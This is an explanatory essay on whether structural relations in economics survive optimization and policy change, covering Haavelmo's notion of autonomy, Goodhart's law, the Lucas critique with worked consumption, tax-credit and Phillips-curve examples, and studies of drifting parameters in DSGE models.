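# Whether structural invariance can survive optimization by an adaptive agent

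## What it means for a relation to be structural

In economics and the study of causation, a structural relation is a relation between quantities that keeps its form when other parts of the system change. The idea comes from econometrics, the branch of economics that fits mathematical models to data. For example, a government that plans to change a tax or an interest rate has records of how the economy behaved under the old one. Before it acts, it needs to know which regularities in those records will persist after the change. Those that persist are structural, but only with respect to a particular set of changes, called the class of interventions. A relation is invariant if it stays the same under every change in that class.

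It is harder to judge whether a structural relation will hold when somebody builds a goal out of it and gives that goal to an optimizer, meaning any person, institution or AI system that chooses actions to raise a score. The score is usually a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for what people want. Even if the link between the two is structural, a higher score may stop meaning a better result. Weather and wear disturb a system without regard to the score, but an optimizer looks for changes that raise it, and may find some that nobody considered when they judged the link to be stable. It may also change the tastes or habits of the people the score should serve. Whether the objective stays valid therefore depends on whether the relation survives the changes that the optimizer can make.

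### The throttle and the laws of friction

The classic illustration comes from the economist Trygve Haavelmo's *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944). A tester drives a car on a flat, dry road and records its maximum speed at each throttle position. The resulting curve may be very accurate, and it is enough for driving at a prescribed speed on that road. But Haavelmo would not advise someone who wants to understand cars to spend time on it, because it doesn't explain how the car works inside and may stop holding as soon as any working part fails or changes. The laws of thermodynamics and friction hold up much better under such changes because they describe how some parts of the car function regardless of what happens in other parts.

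The throttle curve differs from the laws of friction in autonomy, not accuracy. Autonomy is the range of structural changes a relation survives. The curve has little of it because it holds only while many other relations also hold, and some of those are short-lived. On the test road, the curve might well predict speed better than a calculation from the laws of friction would.

Haavelmo credited the term, and many of the ideas around it, to Ragnar Frisch, whom he had assisted in Oslo. Frisch had used it in a memorandum for a 1938 conference on Jan Tinbergen's statistical study of business cycles for the League of Nations. In the memorandum, published much later as *Autonomy of Economic Relations* (1995), Frisch called Tinbergen's work perhaps the most important single advance in the field in recent years, but denied that it tested any theory of business cycles. Tinbergen had more or less assumed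 that the relations he got by fitting curves to data were of the same kind as those in theory, and Frisch thought nobody had yet worked out how the two were connected.

Haavelmo defined autonomy in terms of sets. A structure is a complete system of economic relations, including how people decide, what technology allows and what the law forbids. Ω is a class of structures wide enough that at least one of them would roughly describe the economy in any practically conceivable situation. Each subclass of Ω has a size, which can be read as its importance or its credibility, and a subclass is never smaller than another that it contains. The structures in which a relation A (for instance, a particular demand function) holds form the subclass ω_A. The relation A is autonomous with respect to ω_A, and its degree of autonomy is greater the larger ω_A is compared with Ω. The laws of friction are therefore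 more autonomous than the throttle curve, because they hold in nearly all structures, while the throttle curve holds only in the few where engine, tires and road all stay as they were.

The definition of autonomy is exact, but a relation's degree of autonomy is a matter of judgment, since nobody can list the conceivable structures of an economy. Haavelmo wrote that finding autonomous relations takes intuition and factual knowledge, and that "it is an art." An engineer who weights the conceivable structures by how often wear and weather bring them about may credit a relation with a high degree of autonomy, but an optimizer can still break the relation by seeking out the rare structures in which it fails.

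Haavelmo separated the autonomy of a relation from its persistence in the data. Autonomy concerns whether the relation would hold under hypothetical changes, while persistence depends on which changes happen to occur. A fragile relation can persist for decades if nothing disturbs the conditions it depends on, so a long record of stability is weaker evidence of autonomy than it looks.

### A relation that breaks when the banks change their policy

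Haavelmo called a relation confluent if it results from combining two or more others. A confluent relation can never be more autonomous than the relations it came from, and it is usually less so, because it holds only where all of them hold. He worked through an example based on Knut Wicksell's theory of interest rates and prices, and two of its equations are enough to show how a confluent relation can fail.

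Let E be the amount by which investment, which firms finance with bank loans, exceeds saving. Let ΔP be the yearly rise in the price level and Δr the yearly rise in the banks' interest rate. Then suppose that

ΔP = k × E (the price equation)

Δr = c × E (the banks' rule)

where k and c are positive constants. The price equation is a hypothesis about markets: credit beyond what people save pushes prices up. The banks' rule describes a policy. When the banks notice that they are lending more than they take in, they raise the rate to protect their liquidity, and when they notice the opposite they lower it. Dividing one equation by the other gives a confluent relation:

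ΔP = (k/c) × Δr

If k = 2 and c = 0.5, an observer who never sees the lending figures will find that prices always rise by 4 units for every point the interest rate rises, as long as the banks keep to their rule. If the banks drop the rule and hold the rate still (Δr = 0), this confluent relation predicts stable prices. But if E is 1, the unchanged price equation still gives a rise of 2 units a year. The confluent relation fails because it depended on the banks' rule as well as the price equation.

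Someone who tried to use the confluent relation to control prices would do even worse. A banker who wanted higher prices would take it as a reason to raise the interest rate. In the full model, however, E depends on the rate and turns negative above the "normal" rate, at which lending equals saving. Raising the rate above that level would therefore make prices fall, even though the regularity the banker relied on was real.

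An equation's algebraic form does not show whether it is structural. Haavelmo pointed out that an equation of the same form can be autonomous in one model and confluent in another, and that "there is no formal method" for deciding between them. One has to know, or imagine from general experience, which relation would still hold if somebody relied on it. A claim that a relation is structural is therefore a claim about the world, and more data from the old regime may not help settle it.

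### Structural with respect to what

Haavelmo described autonomy as "a highly relative concept", because any system of relations might follow from a more basic system that survives more changes. The throttle curve, for example, follows from the mechanics of the car, which follow from more general physics. A researcher whose relation has failed may therefore find a more basic one that still holds, but there is no guarantee of finding one that survives every change.

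Later writers kept the relativity and were more explicit about it. Leonid Hurwicz, an economist who had read Haavelmo's study in manuscript, published the definition that econometricians still cite in 1962. James Heckman (2023), in *Econometric Causality*, puts it in a line: the parameters of a structural system are invariant to a class of interventions, and "not necessarily all interventions." Christopher Sims (2002), in *Structural VAR's*, spells out what that demands of a model. The model must specify which of its own elements an intervention changes, and the model so changed must describe behavior accurately after the intervention. In the typical case one block of equations describes monetary policy and another describes households and firms, and the economist swaps the policy block while leaving the other alone. (The Lucas critique is the objection that the other block will move too,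 since people form expectations about policy.)

Sims also complained that economists had come to call a model structural whenever its parameters had a behavioral interpretation, such as a taste for leisure or a rate of technical progress. Some of those models had no explicit variables or equations for monetary and fiscal policy, and he could see no interesting intervention with respect to which they were structural in Hurwicz's sense. In that older sense, a claim that a relation is structural is incomplete unless it names the changes under which the relation is invariant.

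The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined intervention in general as replacing an equation. In a structural causal model, each variable has a mechanism, an equation that sets its value from its direct causes and a random disturbance. To intervene on a variable x, one replaces the equation for x with a chosen value and leaves all the other equations unchanged. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, traces this procedure to a 1943 article by Haavelmo in which the government adjusts its spending to keep income at a given level, while the equations for consumption and private investment stay the same. In 1960, Robert Strotz and Herman Wold turned this into "wiping out" the equation altogether, an operation Pearl writes as do(x).

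Critics have asked what happens when an intervention changes the equation that should predict its effect. Pearl answers that if an action meant to raise x also disturbs other variables or parameters, one should ask for the effect of the whole action, including its side effects, and that the person asking must describe the action properly. This answer is hard to fault logically, but it helps most when the person asking also chooses the action, as a government does when it weighs a policy. It helps the designer of a score less, because the optimizer chooses the action and may choose one whose side effects the designer never thought to describe.

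The philosopher James Woodward (2000) loosened the idea in another way. He calls a generalization invariant if it would continue to hold under a relevant class of changes, and invariance, unlike lawfulness, comes in degrees. A generalization may have exceptions, or hold only over a limited stretch of space and time, and still explain things. His post *Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation* adds that there are different kinds of invariance, depending on what else changes. One kind is stability under changes in background conditions, roughly all the factors that are not on the causal path between the two variables. This usefully corrects the single scale in Haavelmo's definition. A relation can be very stable under background changes but fail as soon as something on the causal path changes, and an overall degree of autonomy would hide that.

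### What an optimizer can change

An optimizer can change the value of a variable, the mechanism that sets the value, or the set of variables that matter to the outcome. A relation that holds under one of these changes may fail under another.

Changing a value is the mildest case, and causal models handle it well. Weichwald and Peters (2020), in *Causality in cognitive neuroscience*, give a small system that shows how. It has three variables:

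Z₂ = N₂

Z₁ = Z₂ + N₁

Z₃ = Z₁ + 5 × Z₂ + N₃

The N terms are independent random disturbances, each with variance 1. Suppose Z₃ is the goal and Z₁ is the proxy. In undisturbed data the covariance of Z₁ and Z₃ is 7 and the variance of Z₁ is 2, so each extra unit of the proxy goes with 3.5 extra units of the goal. Once an optimizer sets Z₁ directly, each extra unit brings only 1. The other 2.5 came from Z₂, which raises both variables and which the optimizer doesn't change. The equation for Z₃ in terms of both its causes still holds exactly, so an objective built on it would have predicted the gain correctly, while one built on the correlation would have overstated the gain by a factor of 3.5.

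Pearl's calculus assumes that setting one variable's value leaves the other mechanisms unchanged, which may be false. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) separates two assumptions: modularity, that mechanisms do not interact with one another, and interventional invariance, that an intervention changes only the mechanisms it directly affects. Interventional invariance is only a rule for rewriting equations in the model, but it is a factual claim about the system, and systems that adapt can violate it. Beretta's example is a patient's immune response to a virus. Past exposure changes how the immune system responds, so the function relating the response to the presence of the virus and individual variation does not stay fixed, even without outside intervention. People adapt in a similar way, as in Haavelmo's example of demand schedules that shift with the consumer's experience.

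The distinction between changing a value and changing a mechanism depends partly on how the model is written. Sims shows that an economist who wants to hold an interest rate on a fixed path can replace the policy equation, add a suitable series of disturbances to it, or let its coefficients vary over time. All three give identical predictions because they leave the equations outside the policy block unchanged. Canova, Ferroni and Matthes, in *Detecting and Analyzing the Effects of Time-Varying Parameters in DSGE Models*, likewise note that the distinction between variables and parameters blurs once parameters can vary, and they rely on convention to separate the two. It matters much more whether the mechanisms that a prediction relies on have stayed the same than which symbol the modeler changed to represent the action.

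An optimizer can also bring in variables that the model left out. Haavelmo distinguished a factor's potential influence, which is how much the outcome would change if the factor changed, from its factual influence, which is how much of the variation in a given set of data comes from it. A factor can have a huge potential influence and no factual influence if it stayed constant while the data were recorded. Haavelmo thought the hope for simple laws in economics rested on only a few factors naturally having a noticeable factual influence. An optimizer has no reason to keep that number small. If changing a previously constant factor raises the score, the optimizer will change it, and past data will not show its effect.

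The relevant variables can also belong to other people. Beretta describes a public competition that selects the ten most competent entrants. Each result depends on the attributes of all the rivals, so an equation that predicts a person's success from that person's own score omits most of the relevant variables. Adding five points to everybody's score doesn't change who is selected. The equation might look accurate when entrants improve one at a time, but it fails when they all respond to the same rule.

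The best-known statement of the general danger is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that any observed statistical regularity tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, two of which need only selection on an imperfect measure. In the causal variant, the regulator's own action changes the relation between proxy and goal. For example, building many windmills where the wind is strong may slow the wind. In the adversarial variant, an agent with different goals causes the collapse. The usual example is a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Manheim and Garrabrant model such an agent as finding a cause of the metric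 that the regulator had not observed, or had seen only as a constant, and then changing it. They add that the size of the problem depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy. A claim that a relation will hold is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the optimization pressure the relation has to withstand, measured for instance by the agent's budget or the number of candidates from which it selects.

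## Economic forecasts that failed when policy used them

When governments use a forecasting model to choose a policy, they rely on relations found in past data to hold under the new policy. By the early 1970s economists had several large models of the American economy, each a system of equations fitted mostly to postwar data, with separate blocks for consumption, investment, wages and prices. They ran the models forward under different taxes or rates of inflation to see which policy gave the best result. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that these exercises could in principle "provide no useful information" about what the policies would do. Even a perfect description of how people behaved before a policy change would be wrong afterwards, he argued, because the change would give them reasons to behave differently.

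Lucas claimed little originality. He wrote that almost everything in the essay was at least implicit in earlier work by Frank Knight, Milton Friedman and John Muth. He also wrote that the founders of econometrics had anticipated most of his criticisms, citing Jacob Marschak and Jan Tinbergen. Haavelmo's idea of autonomy covers the general point, but Lucas did not cite him. Lucas's contribution was to apply one specific reason for failure, people's expectations about policy, to three main blocks of the models then in use.

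### Why the equations change

Lucas wrote the standard framework as a single equation:

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, e(t))

Here y(t) is the state of the economy in period t, x(t) is the outside influences on it, including policy variables such as tax rates, and e(t) is random shocks. F is the form of the equations and θ is the list of their coefficients, such as the share of an extra dollar that households spend. An economist estimates θ from past data, feeds in a path of x for each policy and compares the resulting paths of y. The comparison is meaningful only if F and θ stay the same whichever path the government picks, so this use of the models assumed invariance under a very wide class of interventions.

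But F and θ summarize decisions, and most economic decisions depend on what people expect. To make a sensible saving plan, a household needs some view of how its income usually moves, and θ reflects that view. An economist who holds θ fixed while changing the policy assumes that people will keep the expectations they had under the old policy.

Thomas Sargent (1980), in *Rational Expectations and the Reconstruction of Macroeconomics*, made the point with American football. A team has four attempts, called downs, to advance the ball ten yards, and a team deep in its own territory nearly always kicks the ball away on the fourth. An observer could predict this very well from a season of records. If the league then allowed six downs, teams would want to win as much as before, but nobody who understood the game would expect them to keep kicking on the fourth.

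To quantify his argument, Lucas needed a theory of what people expect. He used rational expectations, Muth's hypothesis that people act on the true probabilities, given the information they have. Under this strong assumption, people can be badly wrong about a particular year, but they don't keep making the same avoidable mistake. Lucas assumed that outsiders can predict how people will respond to a new policy when both groups share a view of what the policy is, but he did not assume that people detect the policy at once.

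The models forecast the next few quarters well, as Lucas agreed. In the standard framework, that would also be good evidence that they could predict the effects of policy, because forecasts and policy evaluations use the same F and θ. But forecasters behaved as if θ changed over time. They often refitted their equations, rarely used data from before 1947, and shifted an equation's intercept when it had erred in one direction for several quarters. Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott had proposed a model in which these habits make sense, because the coefficients drift by a random step each period. If a typical step is 0.01, a forecaster who keeps updating will never be far off about the next quarter. But after 100 quarters the typical drift is 0.1, and it grows without limit. Forecasters can therefore be accurate in the short term while knowing almost nothing about a policy's long-run effects.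 Lucas thought some of the drift came from people slowly adapting to changes in the things they were trying to forecast.

### How much of an extra 100 people spend

Lucas's first example is consumption. In Friedman's theory, people spend a constant fraction k of their permanent income, which is the steady income with the same present value as the income they expect to receive. The discount factor β is what one unit of income next period is worth now. Actual income has a lasting part, which moves up or down by a random step each period, and a transitory part, which is gone the next period. Consumers see only the total. Muth had shown that their best forecast of future income is then a weighted average of present and past incomes, in which each weight is λ times the one for the following period. Putting that forecast into Friedman's theory gives an equation that an economist could fit to data:

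c(t) = k(1−β) y(t) + kβ(1−λ) [y(t) + λ y(t−1) + λ² y(t−2) + …] + a random term

Current income y(t) appears twice, and its two coefficients add up to k(1−βλ).

The value of λ depends on how income behaves. If r is the variance of the lasting steps divided by the variance of the transitory part, then

λ = 1 + r/2 − √r × √(1 + r/4)

Suppose k = 0.9 and β = 0.95. If r is 0.01, so that most movements in income are temporary, λ is about 0.905 and the coefficient on current income is about 0.13. If r is 1, λ is about 0.38 and the coefficient is about 0.57. The two groups of consumers have identical tastes, but the first spends about 13 of an unexplained extra 100 and the second spends about 57, because the second has good reason to expect more of the increase to last.

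Suppose that r is 0.01 and the government announces a permanent supplement of 100 per period. Permanent income rises by 100, so the theory implies that consumption rises by 90 at once. An economist who adds 100 to income in the fitted equation gets a rise of about 13 in the first period. The forecast approaches 90 only as the supplement enters past incomes, reaching about 38 in the fifth period and 59 in the tenth. *The Lucas Critique and Monetary Policy* (John Taylor, 2013) presents the same comparison for a permanent tax cut. The equation described the old data correctly because an extra 100 had usually been temporary, but its forecast is too low here because the government has told people that the supplement will last.

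The error does not always disappear with time. If the announced supplement grows by 2 percent a period, the same equation's forecast settles permanently at about 53 percent of the true effect.

The forecast can also be too high. An announced one-time payment of 100 raises permanent income by only 5, and so raises spending by 4.5. An economist whose equation came from a population with r = 1 would forecast an increase of 57. The United States tried a similar policy in 2008, when it sent households temporary tax rebates. Taylor regressed monthly consumption on its own previous value, the rebates and the rest of disposable income, and found a coefficient of 0.05 on the rebates and 0.21 on other income. The theory predicts a smaller coefficient on the rebates, but both standard errors were about 0.055 and the gap narrowed when he added oil prices, so this is suggestive evidence from a single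 episode.

In these cases, consumers depart from the fitted equation because they know something about the particular payment. A policy can also change λ. Suppose the government pays random supplements that average zero and double the variance of transitory income. If r was 1, it falls to 0.5, λ rises to 0.5, and the coefficient on current income falls from 0.57 to 0.47. The old equation would still correctly forecast average consumption, but not the size of its fluctuations.

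Throughout, k and β stay fixed, and so does the rule that spending follows permanent income. That helps only if the economist knows what people believe about the policy. Lucas thought it would be unclear how to apply even the theory to policies meant to fool consumers. Very little adaptation also broke the fitted equation. These consumers use one piece of public information that the equation leaves out, and none of them is trying to defeat the policy or exploit the forecast.

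### A tax credit that firms expect to end

The second example is an investment tax credit, which lets a firm deduct part of the cost of new equipment from its tax bill. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how much such measures raise investment, and Lucas described their work as conditional forecasting at its best. But Hall and Jorgenson assumed that firms treat every tax change as permanent. A government that uses the credit to fight recessions wants firms to see it as temporary, because a firm that expects the credit to end has a reason to buy equipment sooner.

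The difference comes from the resale value of equipment. Under a permanent credit, the firm buys cheaply today, but its used machines will have to compete with cheap new ones next year. If the credit will lapse, new machines will go back to full price and the firm's machines will gain value. Lucas let the credit switch on and off at random with known probabilities. Let q be the chance that it will be on next year if it is off now, p the chance that it will stay on if it is on now, i the yearly cost of capital and d the yearly rate of depreciation. Switching the credit on then raises the stock of equipment that firms want in proportion to

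1 + i + (q − p)(1 − d)

Lucas took i = 0.14 and d = 0.15 from Hall and Jorgenson. If the credit is rarely introduced but lasts once it is (q near 0, p near 1), the expression is 0.29. If the credit is introduced often and always removed right away (q near 1, p near 0), the expression is 1.99, about seven times as large. For a credit that is typically off for five years and on for one, the expression is about 4.5 times the 0.29 value.

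These ratios come from a simple model in which firms adjust fully within a year, and Lucas expected a more realistic lag to make the second one somewhat smaller. They also measure the swing between "on" and "off" once firms know the pattern, which differs from the effect of introducing the credit for the first time. Estimating the effect of the actual 1962 credit would require knowing what rule firms thought the government was following, and Lucas doubted that anyone could work this out because the policy was so new. Still, the ratios are large enough to show that a forecast could miss most of the effect of a temporary credit even with every technical parameter right.

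### The trade-off between inflation and unemployment

The third example had the most influence on policy. The Phillips curve is the tendency, in past data, for unemployment to be lower when inflation is higher. Lucas explained it through sellers who see the price of their own product at once but cannot directly observe the general price level. When all prices rise unexpectedly, each seller takes part of the rise for a real gain in the value of the product and produces more. Adding up over all sellers gives

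output = normal output + s × (inflation − expected inflation)

with output measured in percent. Suppose s is 0.5 and inflation varies around an average of 2 percent, which is what people expect. In years when inflation happens to be 4 percent, output is 1 percent above normal, and an economist will find a stable trade-off. If the government then holds inflation at 4 percent for good, people come to expect 4 percent and output goes back to normal.

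The slope s can also change. It is proportional to the share of surprise price movements that comes from relative prices rather than the general price level. If the two sources have equal variance, the share is one half. If policy then quadruples the variance of the general price level, the share falls to one fifth, and sellers respond less to any given rise in prices.

Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued in the late 1960s that higher inflation could not lower unemployment permanently. Economists tested this claim by simulating the big models, and the results uniformly contradicted it. Lucas showed that such a test can show a permanent trade-off where none exists. Suppose 60 percent of any rise in inflation usually carries over into the next year, and people know this. Output then responds to this year's inflation with a coefficient of 0.5 and to last year's with −0.3. The usual method adds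 these coefficients to get a permanent output gain of 0.2 for each point of inflation. The true permanent gain is zero, because the −0.3 reflects expectations formed under the old policy, which would change under the new one.

Many economists had meanwhile recommended using the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. According to Lucas and Sargent's *After Keynesian Macroeconomics* (1978), the models of the late 1960s predicted that the United States could sustain 4 percent unemployment with 4 percent inflation. Inflation then averaged 7.1 percent a year in the 1970s, up from about 2.4 percent in the 1960s, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Consumer Price Index*. Average unemployment also rose from 4.8 to 6.2 percent, based on the annual rates in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Where can I find the unemployment rate for previous years?* (2012).

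| Year | Inflation (%) | Unemployment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| 1965 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| 1969 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| 1973 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| 1975 | 9.1 | 8.5 |
| 1979 | 11.3 | 5.8 |
| 1980 | 13.5 | 7.1 |

Up to 1969, the inflation and unemployment figures look like a trade-off that a government could use. After that, both rates drift upward. Lucas and Sargent called this "econometric failure on a grand scale". Levin and Taylor (2009), in *Falling Behind the Curve*, also give direct evidence from surveys and financial market data that expectations moved. Long-run inflation expectations climbed steeply between 1965 and 1969, steadied in the mid-1970s and rose sharply again between 1977 and 1980.

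Oil prices changed as well as expectations. According to Bryan's *The Great Inflation*, the oil embargo that began in October 1973 quadrupled the price of crude, and a second crisis, brought on by the Iranian revolution of 1979, tripled it. *Reacting to the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues, 2017) collects the replies of the Keynesian economists whose models Lucas had attacked, many of whom blamed supply shocks such as these. In Lawrence Klein's model, a change in government spending or taxes produced the usual trade-off between inflation and unemployment, but a jump in food or fuel prices raised both. Otto Eckstein simulated six possible causes in another large model, and only an energy crisis reproduced the rise in both.

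Some Keynesians also tested whether the coefficients had changed. Alan Blinder found no significant break in how inflation depended on its own past between 1955 and 1987. Olivier Blanchard studied the period after October 1979, when the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker turned sharply against inflation. He took a Phillips curve that its builders had estimated in 1978, added later years one at a time, and found its coefficients roughly unchanged up to 1982. However, the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates did shift. This difference may have arisen because bond traders lose money quickly if they misjudge the central bank, while wage contracts change slowly. Bennett McCallum objected that such tests are informative only if people believed the new policy. If they doubted it, they had no reason to change their expectations, and stable coefficients would not be evidence against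 Lucas. The objection is fair, but it makes Lucas's claim harder to test because belief is difficult to observe.

In a 1982 letter to the economist Stanley Fischer, Lucas separated the question of whether shifting parameters are a serious problem for policy evaluation from the question of whether they caused most of the forecast errors of the 1970s. Oil prices and policy changed together in that decade, so its record cannot settle what caused most of the errors. The problem for policy evaluation does not depend on that record. Lucas had presented the paper in April 1973, six months before the oil embargo, and his consumption and tax examples would stand if oil prices had never moved.

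### Comparing rules instead of paths

Lucas's remedy was to treat a policy as a rule. Let g stand for the parameters of the rule, for example how far a central bank raises interest rates when inflation goes up by a point. The rule sets x(t) from the state of the economy, with some random error, and the rest of the economy follows

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(g), e(t))

A change of policy is now a change in g. It alters both the path of x and, through people's expectations, the coefficients θ. The economist has to find out how θ depends on g.

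If the government has only ever followed one rule, past data show θ for that rule alone. To get it for other rules, economists try to derive θ from deep parameters, quantities describing tastes or technology that they expect to stay fixed when policy changes. A model of investment in Sargent's article shows how this works. A firm's capital depends on last year's capital and, negatively, on the taxes on capital it expects:

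a × [T(t) + δ × expected T(t+1) + δ² × expected T(t+2) + …]

T is the tax rate, measured from its normal level, and a and δ come from the firm's technology and costs. If the firm expects T each year to be ρ times its value the year before, the whole expression equals T(t) × a/(1 − δρ). With a = 1 and δ = 0.9, the response to today's tax is about 1.8 if ρ is 0.5 and about 5.3 if ρ is 0.9. Suppose the government makes tax changes more persistent, raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.9. An economist who knows only the old coefficient will keep using 1.8, but one who knows a and δ can calculate 5.3 before the new rule has produced any data.

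Estimating a and δ is difficult because the data show only the 1.8. Firms that ignore the future (δ = 0) and have a = 1.8 would fit that coefficient equally well, but their response would not change under the new rule. Economic theory has to supply the missing information. In Sargent's model, a, δ and the effect of last year's capital all follow from the same few features of the firm's technology and costs, so evidence about one restricts the possible values of the others. Lucas and Sargent wanted to build whole models on such restrictions, with markets that clear and people who act in their own interest on limited information. They admitted in 1978 that nobody had yet built one as detailed as the big Keynesian models.

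The remedy also covers fewer policies than the framework it replaced. Economists can use it to compare rules that people know and understand, but it is of little use for evaluating a series of improvised, unannounced measures. Lucas concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". He argued that economists have no scientific way to evaluate discretionary policy, not that fixed rules always give better results.

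Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, reports an argument by Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon that Lucas and Sargent's remedy is open to the same critique it was meant to answer. If governments change their rules for reasons, people with rational expectations should anticipate those changes, so their behavior under today's rule will already reflect the rules they think might follow. Grossman's answer was to model the government's choices as well.

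Even for a single, well-understood change in a policy rule, the method works only if tastes and technology stay the same, and economists have since found evidence that some of the parameters describing them drift. Lucas thought this assumption was sound, but wrote in 1981 that it "must be defended on empirical, not logical grounds", and that the defense would probably differ between applications.

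## Whether the deeper parameters of economic models stayed fixed

Economists have since built Lucas and Sargent's remedy into dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which many central banks use. In these models, households and firms plan ahead ("dynamic"), face random shocks ("stochastic"), and trade in markets whose prices and quantities all adjust together ("general equilibrium"). The economist writes down what a typical household wants and what a typical firm can produce, then derives how both behave under a given policy rule. *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective* (2022) describes the usual argument for these models, which is that they separate the lasting parts of the economy, such as tastes and technology, from policy and short-run fluctuations.

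The Calvo parameter, θ, is important in many DSGE models but has only a weak connection to tastes or technology. Economists usually reproduce the slow response of prices to events with a device from Guillermo Calvo, in which every firm has the same fixed chance of choosing a new price each quarter. θ is the share of firms that cannot choose a new price in a given quarter, so the average wait between choices is 1/(1 − θ) quarters, or a year if θ is 0.75. In many versions, the waiting firms still raise their prices automatically by part of last quarter's inflation, which economists call indexation. A constant θ means that firms choose new prices equally often whether inflation is 2 percent or 10 percent.

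### A pricing parameter that fell when inflation rose

Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2008), in *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*, tested whether θ and similar parameters had stayed constant in the United States. They used five quarterly series from 1955 to 2000: output growth, hours worked, consumer prices, the Federal Reserve's main interest rate, and the price of investment goods relative to consumer goods. With every parameter fixed, they estimated θ at 0.91. They then let one parameter at a time drift. Each quarter, its logarithm moved part of the way back toward its average and received a random shock. The households and firms in the model knew about the drift and planned for it.

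Some of the movement was expected because it was in the policy rule. The parameter for how strongly the Federal Reserve raises interest rates in response to inflation was around 1 until the early 1970s and reached 6 in one quarter of the early 1980s. But θ, which determines the average wait between price choices, moved as well. The wait was long in the late 1950s, dropped quickly in the 1960s and began to lengthen again in the late 1970s. After smoothing, θ stayed between about 0.65 and 0.9, which correspond to waits of roughly 3 and 10 quarters. Wages also became less sticky as inflation rose in the 1970s, and stickier once it came down. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez called the correlation with inflation strong, but they judged it from smoothed plots and gave no coefficient. They also warned that estimates from 184 quarters of data are fairly imprecise.

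Firms have a good reason to reprice more often when inflation is high. While a firm's own price stands still, other prices rise, and the gap between its price and the one it would choose keeps growing. Suppose that changing a price costs F, that a price x percent away from the ideal costs b × x² a quarter, and that inflation is π percent a quarter. A firm that reprices every T quarters does best to start above its ideal price and end equally far below it. Its average cost per quarter is then

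F/T + b × π² × T²/12

and the cheapest interval is

T = (6F / (b × π²))^(1/3)

If inflation rises from 2 to 8 percent a year, T falls by about 60 percent. A firm that used to reprice every 5 quarters will now reprice every 2, and an economist who fits a Calvo model will estimate that θ has fallen from 0.8 to 0.5. Real firms also change prices for reasons unrelated to inflation, so their response is probably weaker. F and b stay fixed in this example, but θ changes because it summarizes a decision, as the coefficients in the old consumption equations also did.

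Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez read their results as favoring models of state-dependent pricing, in which firms decide when to change their prices. They suspected that the problem extended beyond pricing. For example, DSGE models usually fix how much output responds to extra capital, but that response may change if wages rise relative to the cost of machines, because firms then have a reason to develop technology that needs less labor.

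### What a central bank would have concluded

A parameter can drift without much effect on policy. Schorfheide (2008) checked this in *Comment on "How Structural Are Structural Parameters?"* by fitting a similar model with constant parameters to three separate periods.

| Period | Inflation target (% a year) | θ for prices (90% interval) | Average wait (quarters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955–1969 | 3.8 | 0.78 (0.73–0.83) | 4.5 |
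| 1970–1979 | 6.1 | 0.57 (0.37–0.74) | 2.3 |
| 1987–2004 | 3.3 | 0.79 (0.73–0.85) | 4.8 |

These estimates support the original finding, since firms repriced about twice as often in the decade of high inflation. Schorfheide then used each set of estimates to calculate how much inflation a surprise quarter-point interest rate cut brings for each unit of extra output over the next eight quarters. The ranges for this ratio in the 1960s and the 1970s both largely overlapped with the range for 1987–2004. The estimates of θ differed between the 1970s and the later period, but the estimated effects of a rate cut were much the same.

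Schorfheide also found the inflation explanation "not quite watertight". In the original estimates, θ was lowest in 1965, many years before the inflation target peaked, and by 1980 it had risen a good deal. Indexation was low in the late 1970s, although high inflation should have made it more attractive to firms that could not reprice.

Hurtado's results in *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique* were less reassuring about policy. He fitted a standard DSGE model to a series of 20-year windows of US data from 1948 to 2011, and most parameters drifted. Estimates of capital's share in production ranged from 0.14 to 0.24, and estimates of the response of labor supply to wages ranged from 0.34 to 2.30. Unlike θ, these parameters are supposed to describe technology and tastes directly.

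He then imagined a policymaker who re-estimated the model every year. With data up to 1967, a surprise rate cut appeared to raise output in the first year by twice as much as it raised inflation. With data up to 1973, after several years of loose monetary policy, the two effects were about equal. When the effects were measured over three years instead, the ratio fell from about 2.5 to 1.4. The slope of an old-style Phillips curve fell similarly. A central bank with a modern model could therefore have repeated the experience of the 1970s, seeing an attractive trade-off, using it, and then finding that it had shrunk.

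The two results conflict less than they seem to. Schorfheide asked whether the estimates differed by more than their uncertainty, which was large because there were less than ten years of data from the 1970s. Hurtado compared best estimates, arguing that a policymaker would act on the new number whether or not the change was statistically significant. Neither result is firm evidence that the true effect of a rate cut changed, but the figure a central bank would have used fell by about half. Hurtado does not claim that monetary policy caused the fall, because much else happened in those years.

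### Drift when the true parameters are constant

The estimates may also have moved because the models were wrong. Cogley (2008), in a second *Comment on "How Structural Are Structural Parameters?"*, pointed out that Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez held the policy rule fixed whenever they let θ drift. Suppose the Federal Reserve changed its rule around 1980, and inflation became less persistent as a result. In a model with a fixed rule, a pricing parameter will move to fit the data instead. It is also hard to read the drift in θ as a response to a change in the rule, because those versions of the model contain no such change.

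Cogley had tried a different approach with Argia Sbordone. They let the long-run trend of inflation drift and found that a single θ of about 0.60 could fit five years chosen to span American experience from 1961 to 2003. The model's inflation forecasts had a correlation of 0.98 with those of a flexible statistical model that imposed no theory of pricing. A θ of 0.60 also implies that the median price lasts 4.1 months, close to the 4.4 months that other researchers had found in records of individual prices. So θ may have been constant after all, at least over the range of policies the United States has tried. But the two studies differ in several ways, and Cogley regarded the question as open.

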